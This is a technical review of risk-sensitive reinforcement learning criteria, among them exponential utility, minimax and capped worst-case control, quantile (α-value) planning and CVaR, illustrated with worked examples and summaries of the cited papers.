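*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) develops two versions of Q-learning for the nested discounted criterion and proves that both converge. One learns the exponentials directly. The other tracks their average with a fast-moving estimate and uses the logarithm of that estimate to update the action values more slowly.

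Their example has a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that gives a reward of 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of trapping the agent in a state where the reward is −10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the risk-neutral values are 0.83 for the safe action and 0.92 for the risky one. Under the nested criterion, with a θ of about 0.11 in the formula above, they are 0 and −47.59. Thoppe and colleagues also state that their equation gives the exponential utility of the whole discounted return. That is true in this example, because an agent that plays safe faces no further randomness once it knows whether it is trapped, but it is not true in general, as Jaquette's example shows.

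### Reweighting the surprises

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, took a different route. They objected that exponential utility requires policies that change with time, and they believed that no algorithm could learn it without a model. Borkar's algorithm for the long-run average appeared four years later. Their own method leaves the rewards alone and changes how strongly the agent reacts to surprises. Let δ be the gap that drives ordinary Q-learning:

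δ = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The agent multiplies δ by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative, and updates as usual. With κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. As κ approaches 1, the policy approaches Heger's worst-case solution, and negative values of κ make the agent seek risk. Neuneier and Mihatsch proved that the equation behind the rule has a unique solution for every κ strictly between −1 and 1. The algorithm converges to that solution if it keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, although it converges more slowly as κ approaches −1 or 1.

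In the rare-loss example, the agent switches from B to A when κ is about 0.82, at which point bad surprises count ten times as much as good ones of the same size. This ratio is the same for small and large losses, whereas exponential utility gives large losses disproportionately more weight. But κ has no unit, so multiplying all the rewards by ten does not change the policy.

Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the rule on an artificial stock whose price tends to rise but is more likely to crash the higher it gets. The agent could hold the stock or cash, and paid a fee to switch into the stock. As κ rose, the agent bought in fewer situations. At κ = 0.9 it invested in only five situations, and at κ = 1 it never invested, because a fall in price is always possible.

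They then ran 10,000 simulations for each of three policies, starting from a state in which a crash was likely. With κ at 0.2 and 0.4, the agent had fewer losses than the risk-neutral agent, and its gains were not significantly different. A penalty on variance would also have discouraged large gains. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one artificial market and a starting state chosen because it was risky.

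Su and colleagues found a way to reweight surprises that gives the exponential criterion exactly. Their update, for tasks without discounting, is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ 1 − exp(−θδ) ]

where δ is the same gap with γ = 1. However large a good surprise is, it can raise the estimate by at most η. A bad surprise lowers it by an amount that grows exponentially. If the estimate for option B is 9 and θ is 0.0364, one loss cancels about a thousand normal payouts, so the estimate stays at 9 on average.

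The algorithm converges if every policy eventually reaches the end of the task, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. The gap δ also has to stay within limits the designer sets in advance. If it goes outside them, the algorithm treats θ as above its critical value and returns minus infinity. If the limits are too narrow, the algorithm can reject a problem that has a good solution, and if they are too wide, it takes longer to detect that no good solution exists.

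### Entropic value-at-risk

Su and colleagues also use their algorithm for a related criterion, entropic value-at-risk, in which the designer sets a tail probability α instead of θ:

EVaR(R) = supremum over θ > 0 of { −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θR)] + (log α)/θ }

The supremum is the highest value the expression reaches or approaches. Since log α is negative for α below 1, the second term is a penalty, which is largest for small θ. With α = 1 there is no penalty and the result is the mean. As α falls towards 0, the result approaches the worst possible return.

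The entropic value-at-risk solves two of the problems with θ. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes it ten times as large, so the choice between two options stays the same. In tasks that always end, it also stays finite, because a θ that is too high does not affect the supremum.

Su and colleagues say that entropic value-at-risk closely approximates criteria based on the worst share of returns, but the approximation can fail when losses are rare. At α = 0.05, the mean of the worst 5 per cent of option B's returns is 8, while its entropic value-at-risk is −43.4. An agent using entropic value-at-risk would prefer option A at any α below about 0.986. A designer who sets α to 0.05 expecting moderate caution would get a very cautious agent.

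To find the best policy, the algorithm solves the exponential problem for a range of values of θ, adds (log α)/θ to each result, and keeps the policy with the highest total. This works because one can maximise over policies and over θ in either order. The lowest θ has to be small enough, and choosing it reliably may take several extra runs of Q-learning. Su and colleagues choose it by a rule of thumb based on the estimated range of returns.

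They tested the method on a grid with a cliff, where the robot moves in the intended direction 91 per cent of the time and in each of the other three directions 3 per cent of the time. The robot starts in a random square. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 2, and a fall brings a penalty of between 0.5 and 0.9 and sends the robot to one particular square. In 48,000 simulated runs of the policy for α = 0.2, every return was above 0 and the mean was 1.92. Some returns were negative under the policy for α = 0.6.

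On this grid and in a gambling problem, the learned values came close to the exact ones after about 20,000 samples. Both tasks are small enough to store the values in a table, and the proof of convergence covers only the tabular case.

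## From exponential to minimax: a three-action problem

Under the nested exponential criterion, the can-collecting robot moves from the risk-neutral policy to the minimax one as θ rises. *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Coraluppi and Marcus, 1998) showed that the exponential criterion has these two limits in general, and that at intermediate values of θ it can choose a policy that is worse than the risk-neutral one both on average and in the worst case.

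Their example is easiest to follow in costs, as they wrote it. The cost C of a run is minus its return, so lower is better, and the certainty equivalent becomes

(1/θ) log E[exp(θC)]

### The two limits

As θ approaches 0, the variance and all the higher terms in the criterion's expansion vanish, which leaves the expected cost.

For the other limit, suppose the task has a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions, so that a policy can lead to only finitely many different runs. Let m be the highest cost that has a positive probability, and p that probability. The sum E[exp(θC)] is at least p exp(θm), because it includes that term, and at most exp(θm), because no cost is above m. Taking logarithms and dividing by θ gives

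m − (1/θ) log(1/p) ≤ (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] ≤ m

Since p does not depend on θ, the left side approaches m as θ grows, and the certainty equivalent approaches the worst-case cost. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so above some value of θ the best policy under the exponential criterion is also a minimax policy.

"Worst case" here means the worst outcome that has positive probability. *Finding equilibria* (2025) and *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) prove the same limit for random payoffs in general. They give an example in which a player's payoff is 0 if the game loops forever and 1 otherwise. An endless loop is possible but has probability 0, so the limit is 1.

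The inequality also shows that the certainty equivalent can approach the worst return slowly as θ grows. For option B in the rare-loss example, log(1/p) is 6.9, so θ must reach about 6.9 before the certainty equivalent is within 1 of the worst return. The agent stops choosing option B at a θ of 0.036, almost two hundred times lower. In tasks with many steps, the worst run usually has a probability far below 0.001, so θ may have to be even larger.

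An endless run needs a further argument, because any single path may have probability 0. With discounting, the distant future hardly matters. For the can robot with γ = 0.9, everything after the first 59 steps changes the return by less than 0.1. Coraluppi and Marcus extend the limit to discounted tasks without an end and use this kind of cut-off to find policies close to optimal.

Taking θ to infinity, which gives minimax, can be a mistake. For the patient who is certain to die if untreated, minimax rejects even a drug that cures 99 per cent of patients. With the costs of death and the drug unchanged, the exponential criterion chooses the drug for any θ below about 4.6.

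### Three actions

These limits suggest that adjusting θ gradually shifts the balance between a better average and a better worst case. Coraluppi and Marcus tested this idea on a problem with a single decision. After the agent acts, it incurs a random cost of 0, 1 or 2. Each action has its own probabilities for these costs and its own fee, which is 0 for action 1, 0.01 for action 2 and 0.02 for action 3. The table includes the fees.

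| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible costs | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1.01 with probability 0.98; 0.01 or 2.01 with probability 0.01 each | 1.02 for certain |
| Expected cost | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Worst-case cost | 2.00 | 2.01 | 1.02 |
| Variance | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Certainty equivalent, θ = 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.010 | 1.020 |
| Certainty equivalent, θ = 0.1 | 1.050 | 1.011 | 1.020 |
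| Certainty equivalent, θ = 1 | 1.434 | 1.021 | 1.020 |

A risk-neutral agent takes action 1 and a minimax agent takes action 3. At θ = 0.1, the exponential criterion selects action 2, although action 1 has a lower expected cost and a lower worst-case cost.

This happens over a wide range of θ. The agent switches from action 1 to action 2 at a θ of about 0.02 and from action 2 to action 3 at about 0.93, so it chooses action 2 while θ grows more than forty-fold. A designer who raises θ from 0.01 to 0.1 to get more protection against the worst case instead increases both the average cost and the worst-case cost by 0.01.

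### Efficient, complete and monotonic families

Coraluppi and Marcus describe what a designer would want from such a dial in terms partly borrowed from portfolio theory. One policy dominates another if its expected and worst-case costs are both no higher from every starting state. They treat policies that are equal on both measures as the same policy. A policy is efficient if no other policy dominates it.

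A criterion with an adjustable parameter gives a family of policies, one for each setting. The family is

- efficient, if every policy in it is efficient;
- complete, if it is efficient and also contains every efficient policy;
- monotonic, if turning the parameter one way never worsens the expected cost and turning it the other way never worsens the worst case.

If a family is efficient and monotonic, a designer can adjust its parameter until the trade-off looks right without ever getting a needlessly bad policy. If the family is also complete, it includes every worthwhile compromise.

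The exponential family has none of these properties in general. Action 2 shows that it is not efficient, and the move from action 1 to action 2 shows that it is not monotonic. It is not complete either, because completeness requires efficiency, and it can also leave out efficient policies altogether. Suppose we add a fourth action that costs 0.12 or 1.90 with equal probability. Its expected cost is 1.01 and its worst case is 1.90, so none of the other three dominates it. But the exponential criterion does not select it at any θ, because whenever θ is low enough for the fourth action to beat action 3, action 1 beats the fourth action.

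The family does work well for the can robot, whose expected return falls and worst return rises at each step from searching to recharging to waiting. A designer cannot tell from the value of θ alone which kind of problem they have.

They can find out by computing the whole family. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, proved that in a task with a fixed number of steps, only finitely many policies are optimal for some θ, and each stays optimal over whole intervals of θ. Their algorithm uses the gap between the best and next-best actions to calculate how far θ can move before the optimal policy could change, then moves θ that far. It found 20 policies in a ten-step stock-keeping problem. A designer can calculate the expected and worst-case cost of each policy on such a list and discard the dominated ones. This would remove action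 2, but it would not recover the fourth action, which was not on the list.

### In defence of action 2

Many people would choose action 2 over action 1. It costs 0.01 more, but in return a cost of about 2 occurs in one run in a hundred instead of one in two. Its variance is one-fiftieth of action 1's. Coraluppi and Marcus describe a positive θ as a penalty on variability in cost, and by that standard the exponential criterion does what it should.

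Portfolio theory usually pairs the mean with the variance as its measure of risk, a practice Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace to Markowitz's 1952 work. All three actions are efficient in terms of mean and variance. As θ rises, the agent moves from one action to the next, and each move raises the expected cost and lowers the variance, as a designer would hope.

The example therefore counts against the exponential criterion only for a designer who cares only about the mean and the worst case. A company that runs the same task many thousands of times, for example, may care little about the variance of a single run because the variation averages out, but a regulator may still require it to state the highest cost any run can have. Action 1 is better for this company, but someone who will face the choice only once has good reason to prefer action 2.

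### A cap on the worst case

For the first kind of designer, Coraluppi and Marcus propose a mixed risk-neutral/minimax criterion. The designer sets a cap K, and the agent

minimises E[C] among the policies whose worst-case cost is at most K

If K is very high, every policy qualifies and the agent is risk-neutral. The lowest usable K is the minimax cost, where only minimax policies qualify. In the three-action problem, the agent takes action 1 if K is 2 or more and action 3 if K is between 1.02 and 2. It never takes action 2. If the fourth action is available, the agent takes it for any K from 1.90 up to 2.

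To prove that this family is efficient, suppose some policy dominated the agent's choice. Its worst case and expected cost would be no higher, so it would also respect the cap. But the agent's choice already has the lowest expected cost that the cap allows, so the other policy could be better only in its worst case. Breaking ties in favour of the lower worst case rules this out. Coraluppi and Marcus call the policy efficient "by construction" without mentioning the tie-break, which an algorithm needs.

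The family is also complete, because setting K to the worst-case cost of any efficient policy makes that policy the solution. It is monotonic too, because raising K only adds policies to choose from and so cannot increase the expected cost, while lowering K cannot increase the worst-case cost.

An efficient policy never needs to randomise. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two policies, its worst case is the worse of their two worst cases, and its expected cost is the average of their expected costs. The policy with the lower expected cost therefore has a lower expected cost than the coin toss and a worst case that is no worse.

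The criterion keeps one weakness of minimax, since its limit on losses ignores how likely they are. In the rare-loss example, written in returns, the cap becomes a floor. The agent takes option B if the floor is −90 or lower, and option A if it is above −90 but no higher than 9. If the probability of the loss rises from 0.001 to 0.009, option B still has the higher mean, so the agent still takes B with a floor of −90, even though the loss is nine times as likely. If every available policy can end in disaster, the designer has to allow the disaster or be left with no policy.

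### Why the agent has to remember what it has spent

An agent with the exponential criterion can ignore past costs, but with a cap they determine how much it can still afford to risk.

Suppose the agent faces the three-action problem twice and its total cost must not exceed 3.1. It starts with action 1. If action 1 costs 0, the agent can safely take it again. If it costs 2, the agent has 1.1 left and only action 3 is safe. This policy has an expected total cost of 2.01. An agent that fixes both actions in advance can do no better than 2.02, by taking action 1 once and action 3 once.

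This version of the problem also makes action 2 look better. If the agent starts with action 2, it has enough allowance left for action 1 99% of the time, and its expected total is 2.0102, almost the same as before. If the fee for action 2 were 0.009 instead of 0.01, starting with action 2 would be the best plan, with an expected total of 2.0092, even though action 1 would still dominate action 2 in a single round. So even a designer who cares only about the mean and worst case of the total can have a reason to choose a low-variance action early on despite its fee, because it protects the remaining allowance.

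To plan with a cap, the agent treats the remaining allowance b as part of the state. Let W(s′) be the minimax cost of finishing the task from state s′, and let c be the cost of the current step. An action is allowed if

c + W(s′) ≤ b for every possible next state s′

and the agent picks the allowed action with the lowest expected cost:

V(s, b) = min over allowed a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ c + V(s′, b − c) ]

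The function W and the values V also depend on how many steps remain. With discounting, the agent divides the new allowance b − c by γ at each step, because a cost one step later counts only γ times as much. In a task that never ends, a plan that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead can get close to the best expected cost, but Coraluppi and Marcus note that the designer generally has to let it exceed the cap slightly.

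Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, reached the same idea from game theory and believed they were the first to consider such strategies. In their example, a commuter has to reach work within 60 minutes. The car is fastest on average, at 33 minutes, but can take more than 60 in heavy traffic. The bicycle always arrives in time and averages 45 minutes. The commuter does better than the bicycle by trying the train first and going home for the bicycle after three delays in a row, which takes at most 58 minutes and about 37 on average. The commuter has to count the delays, because the station looks the same after the first delay as after the third.

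Their guarantee is stricter than Coraluppi and Marcus's because it holds against anything the environment can do, including moves to which the designer's model assigns probability 0. As long as the list of possible moves is complete, errors in the probabilities can worsen the average result without invalidating the guarantee.

Planning with the extra memory takes more computation. Bruyère and colleagues make a copy of each state for every possible running total below the cap, plus one for totals that are too high. They delete the copies from which the agent can no longer guarantee success, then minimise the expected cost over the rest. If the commuter counts whole minutes up to a limit of 60, each place on the map becomes 61 states. Counting seconds up to a limit of 3,600 would make it 3,601. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm whose running time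 avoids this kind of growth on every problem.

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related problem, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping the running total of a separate cost, such as fuel, within a budget at every step. They showed that a policy that ignores past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Adding the running total to the state fixes this, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can then solve the enlarged problem. To keep that problem small, they include only the totals that an agent could reach by taking safe actions. If there are still too many, they round the totals and let the agent go slightly over budget.

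Using a policy without memory can make failure much more likely. In the stock-keeping problem of Marthe and colleagues, the aim was to avoid a return below a quarter of the best achievable mean. The risk-neutral policy failed in about 11 of every 100,000 runs, and the best of the 20 exponential policies in about 1.3. A policy that also kept track of its past rewards failed in about 0.06 per 100,000, roughly twenty times less often than the best exponential policy.

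## The α-value: ignoring outcomes rarer than a threshold

In a 1994 technical report, Heger proposed a softer rule than minimax or a cap on the worst case: fix a small probability α and ignore the worst outcomes up to that share. García and Fernández describe the α-value as a return that the policy falls below with a probability of less than α. In symbols it is

the largest x for which P(R < x) ≤ α

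and the agent picks the policy with the highest α-value. (The two versions differ only when a probability falls exactly on the threshold.) Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call the criterion an extension of worst-case control, and at α = 0 the formula gives the minimax value.

Statisticians call this number the α-quantile of the return. Financial analysts call it value-at-risk, usually with the sign reversed so that it measures a loss. In *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024) interpret it as the highest lower bound on the return that holds with probability 1 − α.

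In the rare-loss example, option A has an α-value of 9 for every α. The table gives the α-values of option B and three variants of B.

| Possible loss in option B | α = 0.01 | α = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| −90 with probability 0.001 | 10 | −90 |
| −90 million with probability 0.001 | 10 | −90 million |
| −90 with probability 0.009 | 10 | −90 |
| −90 with probability 0.0004 | 10 | 10 |

With α at 0.01, the agent takes B in every row, even when the loss is a million times as large. With α at 0.0005, it takes A in the first three rows, and would do so even if B's usual reward were a million. The choice depends only on whether the probability of the loss is above or below α.

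At α = 0.01, the α-value of B is also higher than its mean of 9.90, so the criterion is risk-seeking here. With a loss of 90 million, B has a mean of about −90,000. A risk-neutral agent would refuse it, but an agent that ignores the worst 1 per cent of outcomes accepts it. Marthe notes in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that critics of value-at-risk blamed its failure in the 2008 financial crisis partly on this neglect of extreme losses.

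### Many runs, one threshold

A loss that is negligible in one run may be likely over many. The chance that option B produces at least one loss in 1,000 runs is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

but an agent that applies α = 0.01 to each run ignores the loss every time.

Suppose a company has 100 delivery robots that each make ten deliveries a day. If the agent ignores a wreck with a probability of 0.001 per delivery, the company loses about one robot a day. To keep the chance of any wreck in a year below 1 per cent, the company can divide that 1 per cent among the year's 365,000 deliveries, which gives an α of about one in 36.5 million. This works even if wrecks are not independent, because the chance of at least one wreck is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But the company could hardly check the result by counting wrecks, because it would need about 110 million deliveries without one,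 or 300 years of operation, to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is that low.

If the company can recover from each loss, it can apply the threshold to the total return instead. At α = 0.0005, a thousand runs of B have an α-value of 9,400, which corresponds to six losses, while a thousand runs of A give 9,000. The agent therefore refuses a single run of B but accepts a thousand, which an agent using the exponential criterion would never do.

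### Two gambles can look worse than the sum of their parts

When α is 0.0015, one run of B has an α-value of 10, because its loss is rarer than the threshold. Two independent runs produce at least one loss with probability 0.002, which is above the threshold. Their total therefore has an α-value of −80, even though the separate values add up to 20. In finance terms, the value-at-risk is −10 for each run and 80 for the pair.

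This can discourage an agent from spreading its risks. If it puts a double stake on one run of B, it gets 20 or −180, and the α-value is 20. Splitting the stake between two independent runs makes a loss of 180 a thousand times rarer but lowers the α-value to −80, so the agent prefers the double stake. Conditional value-at-risk does not have this defect.

### Why a quantile does not split across time

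An agent that maximises the mean in each later state also maximises it overall. This does not hold for quantiles.

Marthe gives an example with α = 0.25. From the start, the agent moves to state U with probability 1/3 and to state D with probability 2/3. State D gives a reward of 1. At U, the agent can choose either a certain reward of 0.5 or a coin toss that gives 0 or 1.

An agent that begins at U should take the sure 0.5, because the toss pays 0 half the time and so has an α-value of 0. If the agent begins at the start state instead, a plan to take the toss at U returns 0 only one time in six. That is below the threshold, so the plan's α-value is 1. A plan to take the sure 0.5 returns 0.5 one time in three, which is too often to ignore, so its α-value is 0.5. The best action at U therefore depends on what could have happened if the agent had not reached U.

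Marthe points out that this violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing the same third gamble into two others should not reverse a preference between them. The α-value is therefore not an expected utility. Storing the whole distribution of returns in each state does not by itself let an agent choose the best action in each state separately. Marthe proved that, even then, the only continuous criteria that allow this are exponential utilities, with the mean as a limiting case. Minimax also allows it but is not continuous, since an outcome of tiny probability can change its value by any amount.

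### A budget of ignored probability

The agent can still plan backwards if it keeps track of one more number. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017), by Li, Zhong and Brandeau, introduced a value function that depends on the state, the time and the quantile level. Let V(s, α) be the highest α-value the agent can achieve from state s. In the form that Hau and colleagues give,

V(s, α) = max over a and o of min over s′ of [ r + γV(s′, o(s′)) ]

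where the levels o(s′) must satisfy Σ P(s′ | s, a) o(s′) ≤ α

V also depends on the number of steps left. The level α is a budget of probability that the agent may ignore, and the agent divides it among the next states. A state with a level of 1 drops out of the minimum because the agent ignores it completely. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also treats the level as a "risk budget" and makes it part of the state. If α is 0, every level is 0 and the equation becomes Heger's minimax equation.

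In Marthe's example, the agent gives D a level of 0 and U a level of 0.75, since a third of 0.75 is 0.25. At a level of 0.75, the coin toss has a value of 1, so the agent takes it.

The budget can also run out. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B twice, with α = 0.0015 for the total, and chooses B first. Ignoring the possibility that B loses uses 0.001 of the budget. If B doesn't lose, about 0.0005 remains, which is too little to ignore another possible loss, so the agent chooses A and finishes with 19.

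After a loss, however, the agent has no reason to act well. The plan's α-value already ignores that branch, so it would be the same even if the agent's second choice risked a loss of 90 million. This can happen with the execution procedure in Hau and colleagues' paper. When no level on its grid can reach the target any more, the procedure switches to the highest level, which favours actions with a small chance of a high return. This setting is arbitrary, according to a comment in the code. A designer who cares what happens after a failure needs a second rule for those cases, such as maximising the expected return.

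As with a cap on costs, the amount of computation depends on how many different total rewards a run can produce. Marthe shows that this number can grow exponentially with the length of the task, but stays manageable if all rewards are multiples of some fixed unit. One computation gives the best α-value for every α, but the policy that achieves it generally changes with α, and there may be no single policy that achieves all these values.

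### Learning quantiles from samples

Dividing the budget requires the transition probabilities. Hau and colleagues found an equivalent equation that an agent can estimate from samples:

Q(s, α, a) = the α-quantile of [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, u, a′) ]

Here s′ is a random next state and u is a level drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The equation works because a distribution's quantile at a uniformly random level is a random draw from that distribution. Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, uses this fact to prove the underlying identity in two lines.

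The agent does not follow the random levels when it acts. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it works out how much return it still needs,

(Q(s, α, a) − r) / γ

and looks up the lowest level at which it can get that much from s′. This becomes its new α. In effect it carries a target for the rest of the run.

In the simplest way to learn a quantile, the agent raises its estimate Q(s, α, a) by a fixed amount ηα when the sampled value is above it and lowers it by η(1 − α) when the sampled value is below. The estimate settles where a share α of the samples falls below it. For option B with α = 0.01, one loss lowers the estimate as much as 99 payouts raise it. Losses are rarer than 1 in 100, so the estimate rises to 10. Because the steps are fixed, a loss of 90 million lowers the estimate no more than a loss of 90.

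The fixed steps prevent the huge jumps in the estimate that occur with the exponential criterion, but they also make it slow to react. With α = 0.0005 and η = 0.1, an estimate for B that starts at 10 needs roughly 20,000 runs to fall below 9, the value of A, whereas Q̂-learning switches to A after the first loss.

Gilbert and Weng's *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already proposed a form of Q-learning for quantiles. According to Hau and colleagues, it covered only tasks in which the final state determines how good a run was, and the evidence that it converged came from experiments. Hau and colleagues proved that their own algorithm converges to the solution of a slightly altered problem, under conditions close to those for ordinary Q-learning. They made two changes to the problem. They round off the corner in the update rule, because a quantile may not be unique. For example,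 at exactly α = 0.001, any number from −90 to 10 is a quantile of option B. They also replace the continuous range of levels with a grid.

The grid's spacing matters for rare losses. If the grid has 256 evenly spaced levels, any α below about 0.0039 rounds down to 0, where the algorithm gives every action the same lowest possible value. An agent with α = 0.002 would then have no basis for choosing between A and B. The planning theory also allows uneven grids, which could have more levels near 0, but Hau and colleagues tested evenly spaced ones.

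### What the experiments found

Hau and colleagues compared policies on seven small tasks of 100 steps, with γ = 0.9. They planned with a known model and 4,096 levels, then ran each policy 10,000 times. The table gives the 25 per cent quantile of the return, so higher is better. The nested method applies the quantile again at every step. The fixed-level method learns distributions of returns but uses the same α throughout.

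| Task | Tracked level | Risk-neutral | Nested | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walk | −9.11 | −9.72 | −86.10 | −9.20 |
| Inventory 1 | 237.05 | 234.60 | 202.49 | 234.75 |
| Inventory 2 | 968.31 | 957.45 | 953.00 | 953.00 |
| Machine replacement | −2.84 | −2.95 | −20.00 | −18.21 |
| Population | −14,348.60 | −15,077.83 | −14,348.60 | −14,348.60 |
| River swim | 50.0 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
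| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 3.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hau and colleagues' method only ties with most of the others on two tasks, although they write that it consistently outperforms them all. It beats the risk-neutral policy by about 50 per cent in the river and gambling tasks and by about 1 per cent in the inventory tasks. The failures of the other two quantile methods are more striking. On machine replacement, keeping α fixed gives a far worse quantile than ignoring risk.

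Repeated exposure may explain the nested method's result on the cliff. At α = 0.25, a nested criterion can ignore a 0.1 probability of slipping at every step, although the probability of slipping at least once in ten steps is 0.65.

In a separate test with 256 levels, the values Q-learning learned from samples approached those computed by planning, and its policy performed about as well. Hau and colleagues also varied α from 0.05 to 0.95. The smallest α tested is far above 0.001, so the experiments support the method for ordinary bad luck more than for rare disasters.

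For larger problems, Marthe's thesis describes DOLFIN, an approximate algorithm that needs less computation than the exact method. It builds a policy for the α-value out of the policies that are best under the exponential criterion for some θ, so it doesn't have to track the level through every possible total.

### Deadlines and other pass-or-fail requirements

The α-value suits tasks where a result either meets a requirement or fails it, and the size of the failure doesn't matter. If a courier refunds the whole fee for any parcel that arrives after noon, a parcel that arrives at one o'clock costs it no more than one that arrives at five past twelve. The courier can use the α-value to find the earliest delivery time it can promise with 95 per cent reliability. Hau and colleagues mention that data centres use quantiles in a similar way to ensure that cloud services are reliable.

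When a customer has already fixed the deadline, the courier should maximise the probability of meeting it instead. *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process* (Corlay and Sibel, 2023) gives a version of value iteration, the standard planning method for expected return, that does this. The two problems are closely related, because the best α-value is the highest target that some policy misses with probability at most α.

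A quantile is also easy to check when α is not too small. If a bank reports a 1 per cent value-at-risk for each day, losses should exceed it on about ten days in a thousand. Hau and colleagues say that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, kept value-at-risk for one type of credit risk because it is easy to test against past results. Marthe notes that regulators have replaced value-at-risk with conditional value-at-risk for market risk more generally.

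The α-value can also let a designer avoid assigning an exact value to a disaster. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode, where the return measures the plant's yield and it seems inappropriate to include the cost of human lives. The designer only has to score an explosion below every acceptable yield and choose α. This works if some policy keeps the chance of an explosion below α. But an agent that can stay within that limit has no reason to make explosions rarer, and it may accept a probability close to α for a slightly higher yield. The same limit also covers ordinary low yields, so if α is set to 0.05 to permit some of those, the agent may also accept a 4 per cent chance of an explosion. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this by giving the explosion its own probability limit, separate from the return.

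## Conditional value-at-risk: averaging the worst outcomes

With α at 0.01, an agent that maximises the α-value accepts option B even when the possible loss is 90 million. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a later criterion, keeps the tail probability α but also accounts for how bad the tail is by taking the mean of the worst α share of returns. With α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α falls towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

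In the rare-loss example, the worst α share of option B's returns contains the loss, with probability 0.001, and enough normal payouts to fill the rest. For α of at least 0.001,

CVaR = [ 0.001 × (−90) + (α − 0.001) × 10 ] / α = 10 − 0.1/α

For smaller α it is −90. Option A is worth 9 at every α, so the agent takes A when α is below 0.1.

| Possible loss in option B | CVaR, α = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.0005 |
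|---|---|---|
| −90 with probability 0.001 | 0 | −90 |
| −90 million with probability 0.001 | about −9 million | −90 million |
| −90 with probability 0.009 | −80 | −90 |
| −90 with probability 0.0004 | 6 | −70 |

The agent takes A in every row at both levels. At α = 0.01, the α-value of B was 10 in all four rows.

CVaR is an ordinary average of the returns in the tail. If B's loss were half as likely but lowered the return to −190 instead of −90, B's CVaR would be the same for any α of at least 0.001. The same change would lower B's certainty equivalent from 9 to about −5 under the exponential criterion with θ = 0.0364.

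CVaR ignores outcomes outside the tail. If B paid a million instead of 10 in half of its runs, its CVaR at α = 0.01 would still be 0, and the agent would choose the sure 9 over a gamble with a mean of about 500,000. A designer who also cares about good outcomes has to add the mean to the objective in some way.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Many papers define CVaR as the mean of the returns below the α-quantile. This definition works when returns vary continuously, but not for option B. At α = 0.01, option B's quantile is 10 and its correct CVaR is 0, but the mean of all returns up to and including 10 is 9.90, and the mean of those strictly below 10 is −90.

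Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assumed continuous returns for simplicity, but their formula also gives the right answer for B. In terms of rewards it is

CVaR = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − R, 0)] }

Here b is a target return, and the expectation is the average shortfall from that target. A higher target raises the first term but increases the shortfall, which is multiplied by 1/α. For option B with α = 0.01, a target of 0 gives −9, a target of 10 gives 0 and a target of 11 gives −99. The best target is 10, which is also the α-value, so maximizing over b gives both the α-value and the conditional value-at-risk.

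The formula made CVaR practical for investors. It has no false peaks as b varies, and with a finite list of market scenarios, choosing the best portfolio becomes a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. By contrast, value-at-risk calculated from scenarios can have many local optima. Rockafellar and Uryasev tested their method on a portfolio of American shares and government bonds with normally distributed returns. They chose this case because the answer was already known. When returns are normal, the portfolio with the least variance for a required mean return is also the best by value-at-risk and by CVaR. The choice among these criteria therefore matters mainly when returns are far from normal, as they are when losses are rare and large.

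Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that the exponential criterion has the same form as CVaR. Each is the maximum of b + E[u(R − b)] over all b, but with a different function u. For CVaR, u is zero when R is above the target b and falls linearly below it, with slope 1/α. For the exponential criterion, u(x) = (1 − exp(−θx))/θ, which falls more and more steeply as x decreases.

### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". Let c(X) be the certainty equivalent of a gamble X. In terms of rewards, the properties are:

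- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y whatever happens, then c(X) ≥ c(Y).
- Translation invariance: a sure extra amount k adds exactly k, so c(X + k) = c(X) + k.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying the stakes multiplies the value, so c(λX) = λc(X) for any λ ≥ 0.
- Superadditivity: two gambles together are worth at least the sum of their separate values, so c(X + Y) ≥ c(X) + c(Y).

In finance, risk is usually defined as −c(X), so the last property becomes subadditivity, meaning that the risk of a combination is never more than the sum of the separate risks.

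| Criterion | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Superadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| α-value | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Exponential | yes | yes | no | no |

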